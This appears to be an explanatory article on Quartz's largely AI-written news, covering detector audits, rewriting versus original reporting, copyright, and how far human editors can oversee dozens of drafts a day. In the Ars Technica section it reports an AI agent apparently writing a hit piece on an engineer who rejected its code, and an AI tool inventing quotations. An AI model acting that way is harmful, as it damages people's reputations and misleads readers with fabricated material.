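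Press Gazette reasonably judged the articles "largely AI-generated" after reading them and testing a few, but it didn't measure the share that were. Testing a random sample of 100 would give a much better estimate. If the detector flagged 90 of them, it would probably flag between 83% and 94% of all the articles. Desai and colleagues give Pangram's standard price as five cents per 100 words, so checking the entire estimated output of October 8, about 20,000 words, would cost about $10.

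### The audit of American newspapers

Between June 15 and September 15, 2025, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers, mostly by checking each site's feed of new articles about twice a week. They ran all the articles through Pangram, which labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some segments looked human-written and others AI-generated, for a total of 9.1%.

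Errors like those in the table above would barely change that total. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than 200 of Pangram's roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong. Any articles it missed would make the true total higher.

Rates varied widely. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 16.1% of science and technology articles overall, but 67.7% of those at one owner, Boone Newsmedia. In a separate dataset, opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as the same papers' news articles in summer 2025. Guest contributors used AI far more than staff columnists did.

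The closest parallel to Quartz comes from a smaller study in the same paper. Russell and colleagues picked ten reporters who had several flagged articles and had been publishing since before ChatGPT, then traced about 20,000 of their articles. Pangram flagged almost nothing from before November 2022 and 40% of their 2025 output. For the most prolific of the ten, the figure was 90%. A byline with mostly AI text was therefore not new in 2026, although these reporters had previously written for years without AI.

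In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed the use of AI, and the researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. None of the ten reporters disclosed it either. Quartz has a general statement about AI on its site, which is more than the researchers found at most of those newspapers.

Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. The AI articles may still contain reporting. About three quarters of flagged articles with a quotation of more than 50 words had at least one such quotation that Pangram classed as human. Pangram can't show whether a reporter gathered those quotations or a model copied them from another article.

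The audit carries a prominent disclaimer that its results do not establish who wrote any particular article. This caution makes sense because the study flagged about 17,000 articles and investigated few of them. For Quartz, there is evidence besides the scores.

Nobody appears to have repeated the newspaper audit in 2026. The closest later study is by Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share was rising by about eight percentage points a year. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI on only about 10% of English-language pages in July, according to a summary by Relevant Audience. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, which may explain part of the gap.

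Both figures include pages that are many years old, so the share among new pages must be higher. The same summary cites an estimate by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, that 49.9% of new English-language articles on the web in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. If that is roughly right, the base rate for a new web article would be about 50%, even if its publisher had said nothing about using AI.

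## Original reporting, aggregation and rewriting

Press Gazette also judged that Quartz's website articles are mostly rewrites. The detector scores are not evidence for or against this claim, and Press Gazette did not pair any article with its source. Anyone testing the claim would first need to define its terms carefully.

### Four kinds of news article

Original reporting means publishing information that the outlet gathered itself, through interviews, documents, data or observation. Aggregation means briefly summarizing or quoting someone else's report, with credit and a link to the original. A rewrite restates in new words what another outlet or a press release has published, usually in enough detail that readers don't need the source. Republication means running another outlet's article largely unchanged, normally by agreement.

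All four appeared in coverage of one announcement. On October 7, 2026, Google and Unity, which makes software for game developers, launched Playground, a platform that builds video games from text prompts. (Quartz's article about it was the one that scored 85.2% on the detector.) Bloomberg worked mainly from the companies' statement and added share prices and a note by one of its own analysts. The Straits Times' *Google, Unity launch platform to create video games from prompts* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *No Coding, No Problem* are republished copies of Bloomberg's report. NDTV Profit told readers that the text came automatically from a syndicated feed and that its staff had not edited it. Slashdot, a site where people discuss technology news, aggregated the story in *Google, Unity Launch Platform To Create Video Games From Prompts* (2026) by quoting Bloomberg with credit. VGC's *Google officially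 reveals AI game-creation platform, Playground* is mostly a write-up of company statements. It also includes a remark that Unity's chief executive had made to the *Financial Times*, which VGC credited.

The same day, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York released its monthly survey of consumers. Press Gazette also tested a Quartz article about that survey. Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026) includes part of an interview with Neel Kashkari, head of the Minneapolis Fed. For Marketplace's *Consumers are expecting more inflation alongside a stronger job market* (2026), a reporter asked two economists what they thought of the results.

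A useful test for any of these is to ask what the public would not know if the article did not exist.

| Article | What the public would not know without it |
| --- | --- |
| Bloomberg on Playground | its analyst's view that the deal could ease fears about Unity's business |
| Straits Times and NDTV Profit | nothing |
| Slashdot | nothing |
| VGC | nothing, or very little |
| Reuters on the survey | why Kashkari thinks consumers are gloomy |
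| Marketplace on the survey | one economist's view that gas and diesel prices explain the rise |

The test identifies original reporting, which is often only a paragraph or two in an otherwise routine article. It doesn't separate the other three kinds from one another, because the answer for all of them is "nothing", so a reader has to tell them apart by the wording and the credit.

It also ignores how useful a story is to its readers. *Expectativas de inflación de EU subieron a su nivel más alto* (2026), in the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia, reported the New York Fed's figures in Spanish, including the 9.2% rise Americans expected in medical costs. Vanguardia discovered none of this, but some of its readers could not have understood the English release.

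An article can be original reporting whether a person or an AI model wrote the words. The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* describes how reporters at Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* file notes and an AI tool drafts the article. One such article was about a pack of dogs that had been killing chickens, which few people would have heard about without the newspaper. If Press Gazette is right, most articles on Quartz's website, by contrast, take both their wording and their information from elsewhere.

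The headlines that QOSHE collected in late April fit that description. Many concern facts that a company or government agency had just announced, such as Hershey's quarterly sales, the new rate on Treasury savings bonds, or Volkswagen's recall of nearly 39,000 SUVs. Anyone could write those up from the announcement. A few concern plans at a stage when companies seldom announce them, such as Anthropic weighing a funding round at a valuation above $900 billion and SoftBank planning to list a new robotics company. A reporter somewhere probably had to find those out, and nothing suggests that the reporter worked for Quartz.

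Quartz's long feature on technology predictions from the 1990s is harder to classify. All 25 predictions had been in print for decades, but Quartz also drew the general lesson that the forecasters who got the big things right had understood the underlying technology. If nobody had collected and judged those predictions before, the feature added something, even if all the wording came from a model.

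### How a language model turns a source into a short article

Quartz has not described its process in any detail, but any system for rewriting news has to do roughly the same jobs, and software can now take on all of them. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports on publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI to research, write and fact-check.

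The system first chooses a source, for example by monitoring feeds of press releases and other outlets' articles. A bad choice is hard to repair, because a model working from only one text will repeat that text's mistakes. The system also needs to track what it has already covered. Quartz's 2025 software apparently did not, since Gizmodo found that it had published the same story about Samsung phones twice under two headlines.

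Next the model extracts facts such as figures, names, dates and perhaps a quotation. Most omissions of context happen at this step, because a 400-word article has no room for every qualification and the model has to predict which ones matter. One example is the Rio Times' *US October Inflation Outlook Holds at 3.9%* (2026), which its publisher labels as the work of an "automated AI newsroom". It covers the New York Fed's survey for the following month. One of the key facts listed at the top is that more people expected unemployment to rise than at any time since April 2020. That is arguably bigger news than an unchanged inflation figure, yet the rest of the article adds nothing about it, not even the percentage. The article also discusses the effects abroad of a Fed that "cannot cut rates", but according to Reuters, the Fed had raised rates in September and expected to raise them again by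 the end of the year. The model may have filled in the background from older material.

Rephrasing can change a claim's meaning or drop its attribution, so that what analysts at one bank think is stated as fact. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* gives an extreme example from an earlier generation of tools. A site that had apparently copied an article about *Star Wars* addressed its readers as "war of stars fans". Current models rarely make errors that crude, but they can still produce sentences that don't fit the facts. The Rio Times, probably following a fixed template, put its details under the heading "Why It Moved", although expected inflation was 3.9% in both months.

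Quartz reported in its headline on the New York Fed's September survey that Americans' inflation expectations had risen to a three-year high. This was accurate, since expected inflation over the next year rose from 3.6% to 3.9%, the highest since May 2023. But the bank's own headline was *Short- and Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Increase; Labor Market Expectations Improve*, and Quartz left out the good news about jobs. Reuters also left it out of its headline, while Marketplace included both findings. Omissions of this size are ordinary in headlines, and it would be unfair to blame this one on AI.

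Last, the system adds credit and links. The software often reads information on a site other than the outlet that first reported it. In those cases, a program that records only the web address will credit the wrong outlet.

### A Quartz article on unemployment claims

Quartz published *U.S. unemployment claims just plunged to their lowest level* under the AI-assisted reporter's byline on April 30, 2026. It is a good example to follow from source to article because several other outlets covered the same figures within hours. The Labor Department had announced that 189,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the week ending April 25, down from 215,000 the week before.

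Quartz got these numbers right and credited its sources well in its opening paragraph. The Associated Press got the comparison with 1969 from a research firm, High Frequency Economics, not from the Labor Department's figures for the week, and Quartz named both the AP and the firm.

The forecast came from another source. In what appears to be the AP report, as PBS published it, analysts had expected 214,000 claims, according to the data firm FactSet. Quartz's subheading has 212,000, the same figure as Bloomberg's *US Jobless Claims Plunge to 189,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026), which took it from Bloomberg's own survey of economists. So whoever or whatever wrote the Quartz article combined at least two sources. Neither forecast is wrong, but the subheading attributes its figure only to "analysts".

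The same subheading mistakenly describes the weekly drop of 26,000 as "well below" the 212,000 that analysts expected, which compares the size of a fall with a forecast of the total. The correct comparison was with 189,000, which the subheading leaves out. Most readers would work out what Quartz meant. This kind of error can occur when a person or program combines two correct sentences into one.

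More importantly, the record low was mostly noise in a volatile weekly series. Econofact's *Did jobless claims one week in April 2026 reach the lowest level* (2026) confirmed the record a month later, by which time the figure stood at 190,000. But the other three weeks of April averaged 213,667, and the averages for March and April differed by only 250 claims. Nothing in Quartz's headline suggests this. Bloomberg also used "plunge" in its headline, and took the figure as a sign that announced job cuts had not yet led to many layoffs. A rewrite repeats this kind of emphasis from its sources, and a reporter who compared the figure with the previous few weeks might have questioned it.

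A rewrite under a traditional reporter's byline looks much the same. Giles's article for the business site Sherwood, *US jobless claims have sunk to the lowest level*, used the same AP comparison and the same forecast. It has a small error too, because it credited the 212,000 figure to "Bloomberg analysts" when Bloomberg had surveyed economists. On this evidence, Quartz's article was about as good as its competitor's. Without Quartz's article, the public would still have known everything in that opening paragraph.

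### The sourcing faults of January 2025

The best-documented problems with Quartz's sources involve the "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", an openly automated byline that G/O Media ran before it sold the site.

The system listed three sources for its piece on Novo Nordisk's agreement to cap insulin prices and settle a lawsuit. The first was an article from Devdiscourse, a site that Harrison Dupré judged to be automated as well. The article had no named author and no sign of original reporting. Its illustration was an AI-generated version of Novo Nordisk's logo, with the name misspelled "NORDIISK" and the meaningless word "STIAPLAME" underneath. A human editor who opened the link would probably have looked for another source. Gizmodo found that a profile of the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also listed Devdiscourse as a source, along with the BBC and *Forbes*.

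In other articles the system credited MSN or Yahoo for reporting that those sites had only republished, including work by *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Aftermath traced the two sources listed for the article about Reddit communities that had banned Twitter links. One was a Yahoo page that republished a *Daytona Beach News-Journal* story, and the other was a *New York Post* article that cited NBC News. Quartz listed neither the *News-Journal* nor NBC as a source. The technology site TechCrunch also complained that Quartz had used the system to rewrite one of its articles.

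These are faults of credit and source selection. Harrison Dupré, Gizmodo and Aftermath did not identify a false statement that had reached Quartz's readers through Devdiscourse, although the risk is obvious. The faults are also not evidence about Quartz's 2026 articles, because the site now has a different owner, may well use different software, and has access to much better language models. The article on unemployment claims carefully credits the AP, which is slight evidence that the sourcing has improved. Finding out whether it has would require checking the sources of a few dozen recent articles, and nobody has published such a check.

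### The case for rewriting and the case against it

Newsrooms rewrote each other's stories long before language models existed, and much of the practice is harmless. When the New York Fed releases a survey, it wants people to hear about it. Readers who follow business news on one site benefit from finding the main figures there in a few hundred words, and no other outlet loses an exclusive. Jamie Heller, editor-in-chief of Business Insider, defended its AI news desk on similar grounds in TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Heller said more reporting wouldn't necessarily "add a ton of value" to the desk's stories, such as lottery jackpots and politics briefs. If a machine can write those, reporters have more time for phone calls and meetings, which Heller said AI doesn't do at all.

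This defense is much weaker when the source is another outlet's reporting. Reuters had to get an interview with Kashkari, but a competitor can restate the best line in seconds, and many readers will then have no reason to visit Reuters, which paid for the work. Credit and a link reduce the harm somewhat because some readers will click through, but a rewrite that covers everything interesting gives them little reason to. In the worst cases there is no credit. The site where 404 Media found the phrase "war of stars fans" had closely copied an article published by Distractify a day earlier, and had taken another from Heavy.com with the watermark still on the artwork. One author listed there had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours, not far below Quartz's count. Press Gazette did not accuse Quartz of that kind of copying.

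Errors also accumulate when a story is rewritten repeatedly. If each rewrite has a 3% chance of introducing a new mistake, the chance of at least one mistake after three rewrites is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. Corrections don't pass easily from one version to the next. If NBC had corrected its report on the Reddit bans, the *New York Post* would have had to notice, and then Quartz would have had to notice the *Post*'s change.

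The main issue is therefore the choice of source. Rewriting a government release does other newsrooms almost no harm, whether a person or an AI does it, but rewriting a rival's exclusive has always been a little parasitic, and doing it dozens of times a day makes it more so. Outsiders can't tell how Quartz's output divides between the two, though the April headlines suggest that official announcements are the larger part.

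### Copyright and "hot news"

American copyright law protects the way an author expresses something but leaves the facts free for anyone to use. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about copied telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that hard work in collecting facts does not give anyone a copyright in them. Anyone may therefore report that a company is planning a share sale, even if a competitor spent months finding out. That freedom does not extend to copying the competitor's sentences, or to paraphrasing them so closely that their structure and style survive. Works of the federal government have no American copyright, so Quartz could have reprinted the Labor Department's release word for word.

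News organizations may also be able to use the "hot news" doctrine against competitors that copy their reporting. During the First World War, the International News Service took war news from the Associated Press's bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and telegraphed it to its own newspapers. Because of the time difference, its western papers could print the news as early as the AP's did. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled that the AP could stop a direct competitor from selling its news while it was still fresh, but could not stop the public from repeating it.

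That rule survives only in the law of some states, including New York, and federal copyright law overrides most claims of this type. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall* (2011), several banks sued a website that published their analysts' stock recommendations before the banks had finished telling their clients. A federal appeals court in New York ruled for the website, reasoning that the banks were making news with their recommendations and could not control who reported it. The website had also done its own work to collect the recommendations and had credited the banks.

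An outlet whose exclusive Quartz rewrote would have a somewhat better case than the banks because, like the AP in 1918, it would have gathered the news rather than created it, but it would probably still lose. Under the New York test, it would need to show, among other things, that such free-riding threatened its existence or the quality of its reporting. One short rewrite that credits the source hardly does that. Thousands of rewrites might, if a court were willing to consider them together.

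Close paraphrase is the more realistic legal risk. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal court in Manhattan, refused to dismiss a claim against the Canadian AI company Cohere by a group of publishers, including *Forbes* and *The Guardian*. The publishers argued that Cohere's model gave users summaries that could replace their articles. Cohere said it had only repeated facts, but McMahon held that some of the summaries plausibly went beyond the facts and followed the originals' organization and style. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it concerned a chatbot's answers rather than a news site's articles. The same reasoning would apply to news sites, though. A model is on safe ground if it takes five facts from a report and builds its own short article around them, but it may not be if it rewords the report paragraph by paragraph.

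## Human oversight of fifty stories a day

An editor can catch a muddled comparison, a missing attribution or a paraphrase that follows its source too closely. Quartz promises readers such an editor when it describes its AI work as "always with human editorial oversight". The phrase means that a person checks an article and can change or stop it, but the amount of checking can vary greatly.

### Four things the phrase could mean

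The lightest form of oversight is approving headlines. An editor who scans 52 headlines can reject an unsuitable subject or spot a duplicate, like the Samsung story that Quartz's software published twice in 2025. Reading the text takes longer but catches sentences that make no sense. An attentive reader would probably have questioned "X $TWTR-rays", or the subheading that described a drop of 26,000 as "well below" a forecast of 212,000.

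An editor can catch a wrong number that looks plausible only by comparing the article with its source, which also exposes invented quotations. To find out whether the source itself is wrong or misleading, the editor has to check the facts independently, for example by looking up earlier weeks of unemployment claims and seeing that April's record low was mostly noise.

Quartz's wording fits all of these. It would also fit an arrangement in which a journalist supervises the software and steps in only when somebody complains. For the promise to protect readers from mistakes, four things need to be true:

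1. A person sees every article before publication.
2. That person has time to check it.
3. People notice the errors that language models make.
4. The person can stop an article, and does so when it is wrong.

### Who sees the articles

The word "always" is the main public evidence that a person sees every Quartz article before publication. Some introductions appear to include human input, which suggests that a person saw those articles. The uncorrected stock symbols suggest that a person does not see every article, unless the software inserted them after an editor had finished.

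It is also unclear who would check the stories. Redbrick kept two editors in 2025 and has hired since. But a reporter position that Dan Hirschhorn, the editor-in-chief, advertised in 2026 was "not a daily news job", according to Press Gazette, and would involve features and longer investigations. Quartz has not published how many people edit its daily news.

Under its previous owner, G/O Media, Quartz almost certainly published articles that nobody had checked. In a short newsletter item in *Panic in public radio*, Smith and Tani (2024) reported that G/O had spent about a year using a ChatGPT-powered tool to turn securities filings into hundreds of Quartz articles a day. G/O switched the tool off in early December 2024 because it had sometimes published the wrong company name or another company's figures. Even at 200 articles a day, each person in a newsroom of about a dozen would have had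 to check about 17 on top of their own work.

An editor reading quickly would also have missed those errors, because another company's revenue looks as plausible as the correct figure. The editor would have had to check the filing to catch them. Seven weeks after the shutdown, G/O extended its AI byline from earnings reports to general news.

### How long checking takes

Nobody outside Quartz knows how its staff divide their time, so this calculation is only an illustration. If one person checked all 52 articles from October 8 in an eight-hour day, they would have about 9 minutes (480 ÷ 52) for each. The calculation also assumes that an average article has 385 words and eight facts worth checking, that its source is about as long, and that the checker reads 240 words a minute.

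| Kind of check | Assumed work on each article | Time for each | Time for 52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the headline | a glance | 15 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Read the text | 385 words | 1.6 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Compare it with the source | read both, then find eight facts at 30 seconds each | 7.2 minutes | 6.2 hours |
| Verify independently | read it, then check eight facts at 2 minutes each | 17.6 minutes | 15.3 hours |

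One person could therefore read all of a day's stories in a morning. Someone who did nothing else could just about compare every article with its source, but someone who also has to choose the sources, prompt the model and tidy the introductions could not. Independently verifying a day's stories would take nearly two full working days.

Different assumptions could change the result a lot. Two full-time checkers would have 18 minutes for each article, barely enough to verify everything, and so would one checker on a day with 27 articles, the number QOSHE listed for April 30. An article with only three facts to verify takes 7.6 minutes, and many short market reports have few more facts than that. But a feature as long as the one on technology predictions would take nearly 40 minutes just to read.

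Automated checks could save the most time. If software reliably cleared six of the eight facts and left two for the editor, verification would take under five hours a day. Current systems are good enough to help. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems combined caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter here because an editor has to spend time on each one.

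Omissions are a particular weakness for a site that rewrites other people's news. Based on interviews with newsroom staff, *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) makes the similar point that journalists' checks of what an AI system returns can't reveal a relevant source the system never retrieved.

Automated checkers can also check less when they expect few errors. In the experiments in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed AI drafts about company financial statements and could look up the true figures one line at a time. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3%, although it was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer lines per draft. It corrected the draft all 20 times that a lookup exposed a wrong figure, so the errors it missed were ones it hadn't looked up. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but an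 editor who believes that the drafts are nearly always right has the same reason to skip the lookup.

### What people miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) divides its mistakes into errors of commission, where a person accepts something false from the machine, and errors of omission, where a person fails to notice a problem the machine missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found the bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel. An editor whose name is on the article may therefore be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment.

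Few experiments have tested journalists. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists used an AI tool to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. An editor then found six major and eight minor errors in the scripts they had been ready to film. Four of the major errors and five of the minor ones came from the AI. The study was very small, and many of the errors were matters of quality, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. But one exchange is a good example of automation bias. The editor asked whether the phrase "training my own railings" in one script was a local expression, and the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

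*EduPanel* (2026) has better data, but from a task less similar to news editing. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If that pattern holds for news, an editor is more likely to notice a profit reported in trillions instead of billions than a forecast of 214,000 that should be 212,000.

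People may also be poor judges of how well they are checking. In three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewing the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects. They had run generic checks when they needed ones that could expose the particular fault. Reading a news article for grammar and flow is a similarly generic check.

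People seem to rely more on AI output the more of it they see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who judged answers from language models relied on surface features such as length, formality and the number of citations. Over time, they also became more willing to accept speculative content as "good enough". Someone who reviews dozens of fluent business articles a day has more opportunity to become lenient in this way than someone who reviews two.

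Better models do not necessarily make the checker's work easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. An editor keeps looking when one article in three has a mistake, but when only one in 200 does, the editor may go four working days without finding anything and will probably have stopped opening the sources by then. Readers are still better off because there are far fewer errors, but the human check contributes less to that than the promise suggests.

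These studies are about scripts, ratings and software, and none measured how often an editor catches a factual error in an AI-written news article. A reasonable guess is that an attentive reader catches around half of the errors. An editor who compares every figure with the source could catch many more.

### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

A respected newsroom with much more time per article can also publish false quotations. On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had apparently written a hit piece on the engineer Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The article had two authors and included several quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written. He pointed this out in the comments under the article.

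Ars Technica withdrew the article. Its *Editor's Note* (2026), dated February 15, attributed the quotations to an AI tool and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". The site reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. It later dismissed its senior AI reporter, who had co-written the article, as Futurism first reported.

Shambaugh, quoted by OSNews, said the blog blocks AI agents and guessed that a model unable to open the page had produced plausible quotations instead, which nobody checked. That explanation fits the facts. Searching the blog for one of the quoted phrases would have taken less than a minute. Because the quotations read well, the failure had much more to do with the kind of check than with a shortage of time.

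Ars Technica already prohibited AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. OSNews objected that this rule did not cover using AI to research or summarize sources, which seems to be how the trouble started. Quartz's promise of oversight has the same gap because it does not mention sources.

### The power to stop an article

An editor who finds a mistake must also be able to act on it, which requires that the software wait for approval before publishing and that the editor can reject a draft without being penalized for a lower story count. Quartz has not described either arrangement or published how many drafts its editors reject, which would be the most direct evidence of their control. If an editor approved all 52 drafts on a typical day, either the model would be extraordinarily good or the editor would not be exercising much control.

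*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) is a study of four Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election. All four had trained their staff extensively and had guidelines saying that a person should approve AI-generated content before publication. Yet managers at two of them, the newspapers Dagbladet and VG, said their organizations needed to become more tolerant of AI errors while they experimented. The AI manager at the broadcaster TV2, by contrast, said that two or three errors in every AI-assisted story would not be acceptable. The same approval step can therefore stop different articles, depending on how much error managers will tolerate.

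Newsroom staff interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* insisted that journalists own their stories, but said they had limited capacity to verify them. The researchers warn that this can turn a journalist into a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed when an automated system fails because of other people's decisions. The term would fairly describe a reporter whose name is on 52 articles a day if an editor or owner set the quota and configured the software. If the reporter designed the workflow, it would be easier to say who was responsible.

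G/O stopped its filings tool in December 2024, after readers had seen the wrong names and figures. This shows that people could turn the system off, but not that they could stop an individual bad article before publication.

### How many errors there are to catch

The most widely cited audit of AI and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Altogether, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found that 45% had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader or do comparable damage.

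Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research company, repeated the study in Polish with 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska (2026) compared them with the originals in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

| Answers with at least one | EBU and BBC, 2025 | Polish repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
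| significant issue of any kind | 45% | 46% |
| significant sourcing problem | 31% | 27% |
| significant accuracy problem | 20% | 19% |

The EBU study's 45% rate of serious flaws can't be applied to Quartz's articles. Sourcing was the largest problem the study found, and that category included answers with no links. The assistants had to find their own sources, and several named the wrong Pope because they relied on old information. A model that rewrites today's press release is given the current facts. The study tested free assistants from mid-2025, which were well behind the models a publisher could use in October 2026, and no editor had reviewed their answers.

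The EBU's findings on quotations are more relevant to rewriting. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy. Some assistants altered quotations even when they cited a page with the correct words. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". One would expect such errors from a system that is good at paraphrasing and does it even inside quotation marks.

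Results also depend heavily on the questions asked. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compared two audits of chatbots before the November 2026 US elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1%. This nearly eightfold difference between audits about the same elections is a reason to be cautious about applying either figure to business news.

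The audit closest to Quartz's task examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis collected overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and checked each claim against its cited sources. About 11% of the claims lacked support or contradicted the source, according to WashU (2026). A claim without support may still be true. An overview draws on about eight sources, so a rewrite of a single article should do better.

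A rough formula shows what such rates would mean for a busy site. If a site publishes *N* articles a day with *k* facts in each, a share *e* of those facts is wrong in the draft, and the editor catches a share *c* of the errors, then

errors published a day = *N* × *k* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

The table uses 52 articles with eight facts each and the 44% catch rate from *EduPanel*. It is another illustration, since none of these rates comes from Quartz.

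| Share of facts wrong in the draft | Errors drafted a day | Errors published a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 46 | 26 |
| 1% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.2, or one every four days |

Over this range, the model's accuracy affects published errors far more than the editor does. Raising the editor's catch rate from 44% to 88% would cut published errors by about four fifths, while moving from the top row to the bottom row cuts them by 99%.

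Quartz's earlier software made serious factual errors. In early 2025, Futurism found an article under the "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" byline about two NASA astronauts on the International Space Station. According to the article, their mission was extended so they could do maintenance outside the station. They were actually stuck there because of faults in Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Anyone who followed space news would have noticed the error, but a business editor with a few minutes to review the article might have missed it because the false explanation sounds reasonable.

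### Human error and newer models

Defenders of AI-written news can fairly reply that human reporters make mistakes too. The EBU acknowledges this in its report and adds that news organizations have procedures for correcting errors. Sherwood's traditionally bylined article on April's unemployment claims had a small error, and so did Quartz's. Quartz's articles should therefore be judged by whether they are worse than the ones a person would have written.

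The fact check of newspaper articles by Russell and colleagues is the best direct comparison. If its rates applied to Quartz's 52 articles, about 21 would contain a false or invented claim, compared with two or three if people had written them. The articles flagged as AI-generated in that check had all passed whatever review their newspapers gave them. The estimate of 21 is probably too high for October 2026, because language models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

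Tests on news show some of that improvement. When the BBC compared its own answers from December 2024 with those from mid-2025, the share with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots gave mostly correct answers and resisted well-established falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although AI summaries above search results did worse.

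The remaining errors can be hard to spot. In Full Fact's test, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to August 1, but left in those on August 1 itself. The subtraction was correct and the answer was only slightly off. An editor would not have found 12,210 in the source and would have had to work out where it came from. A business site that calculates its own percentages and year-on-year changes can make the same kind of mistake.

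Newer models therefore make the case for Quartz's approach considerably stronger than it was in 2023 or even early 2025, mainly because they make fewer errors. A lower error rate is a different assurance from the one Quartz gives its readers. In 2015, when 60 people produced Quartz's daily output, each article had a writer who knew where its facts came from. A person who approves 52 machine-written drafts has to work that out for each one.

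Nobody appears to have published an audit of Quartz's errors in 2026, so the site's true error rate could be near either end of these estimates. At the pace assumed above, one person could verify a random sample of 100 articles in about 29 hours, less than a working week.

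## Bylines and AI labels

A reader who wants to know where the facts in a Quartz article came from has little to go on except the text and the byline. Readers usually take a byline to mean that the named person did the work, will answer for any errors, and can be contacted. The Quartz byline falls short of all three expectations, most of all on contact, which would be the easiest to fix.

### What readers expect from a byline

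At a traditional newspaper, the reporter named on an article gathered most of the facts and wrote most of the sentences. If Press Gazette is right about Quartz's articles, other outlets and press offices gathered the facts and a language model wrote most of the sentences. The named reporter may have picked the sources, prompted the model and improved the introductions. That is real work, but few readers would guess from a byline that this was the reporter's role. Quartz credits the reporting in some articles, such as the April one on unemployment claims, which named the Associated Press in its first paragraph, but nobody has found a similar credit for the wording.

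Bylines have always given reporters a little too much credit, since editors rewrite reporters' work and reporters rewrite each other's. Sherwood's article on the same unemployment figures was also a rewrite under one person's name. But someone who rewrites a story by hand has at least read the source, and readers can't assume that of a reporter credited with 52 articles in a day.

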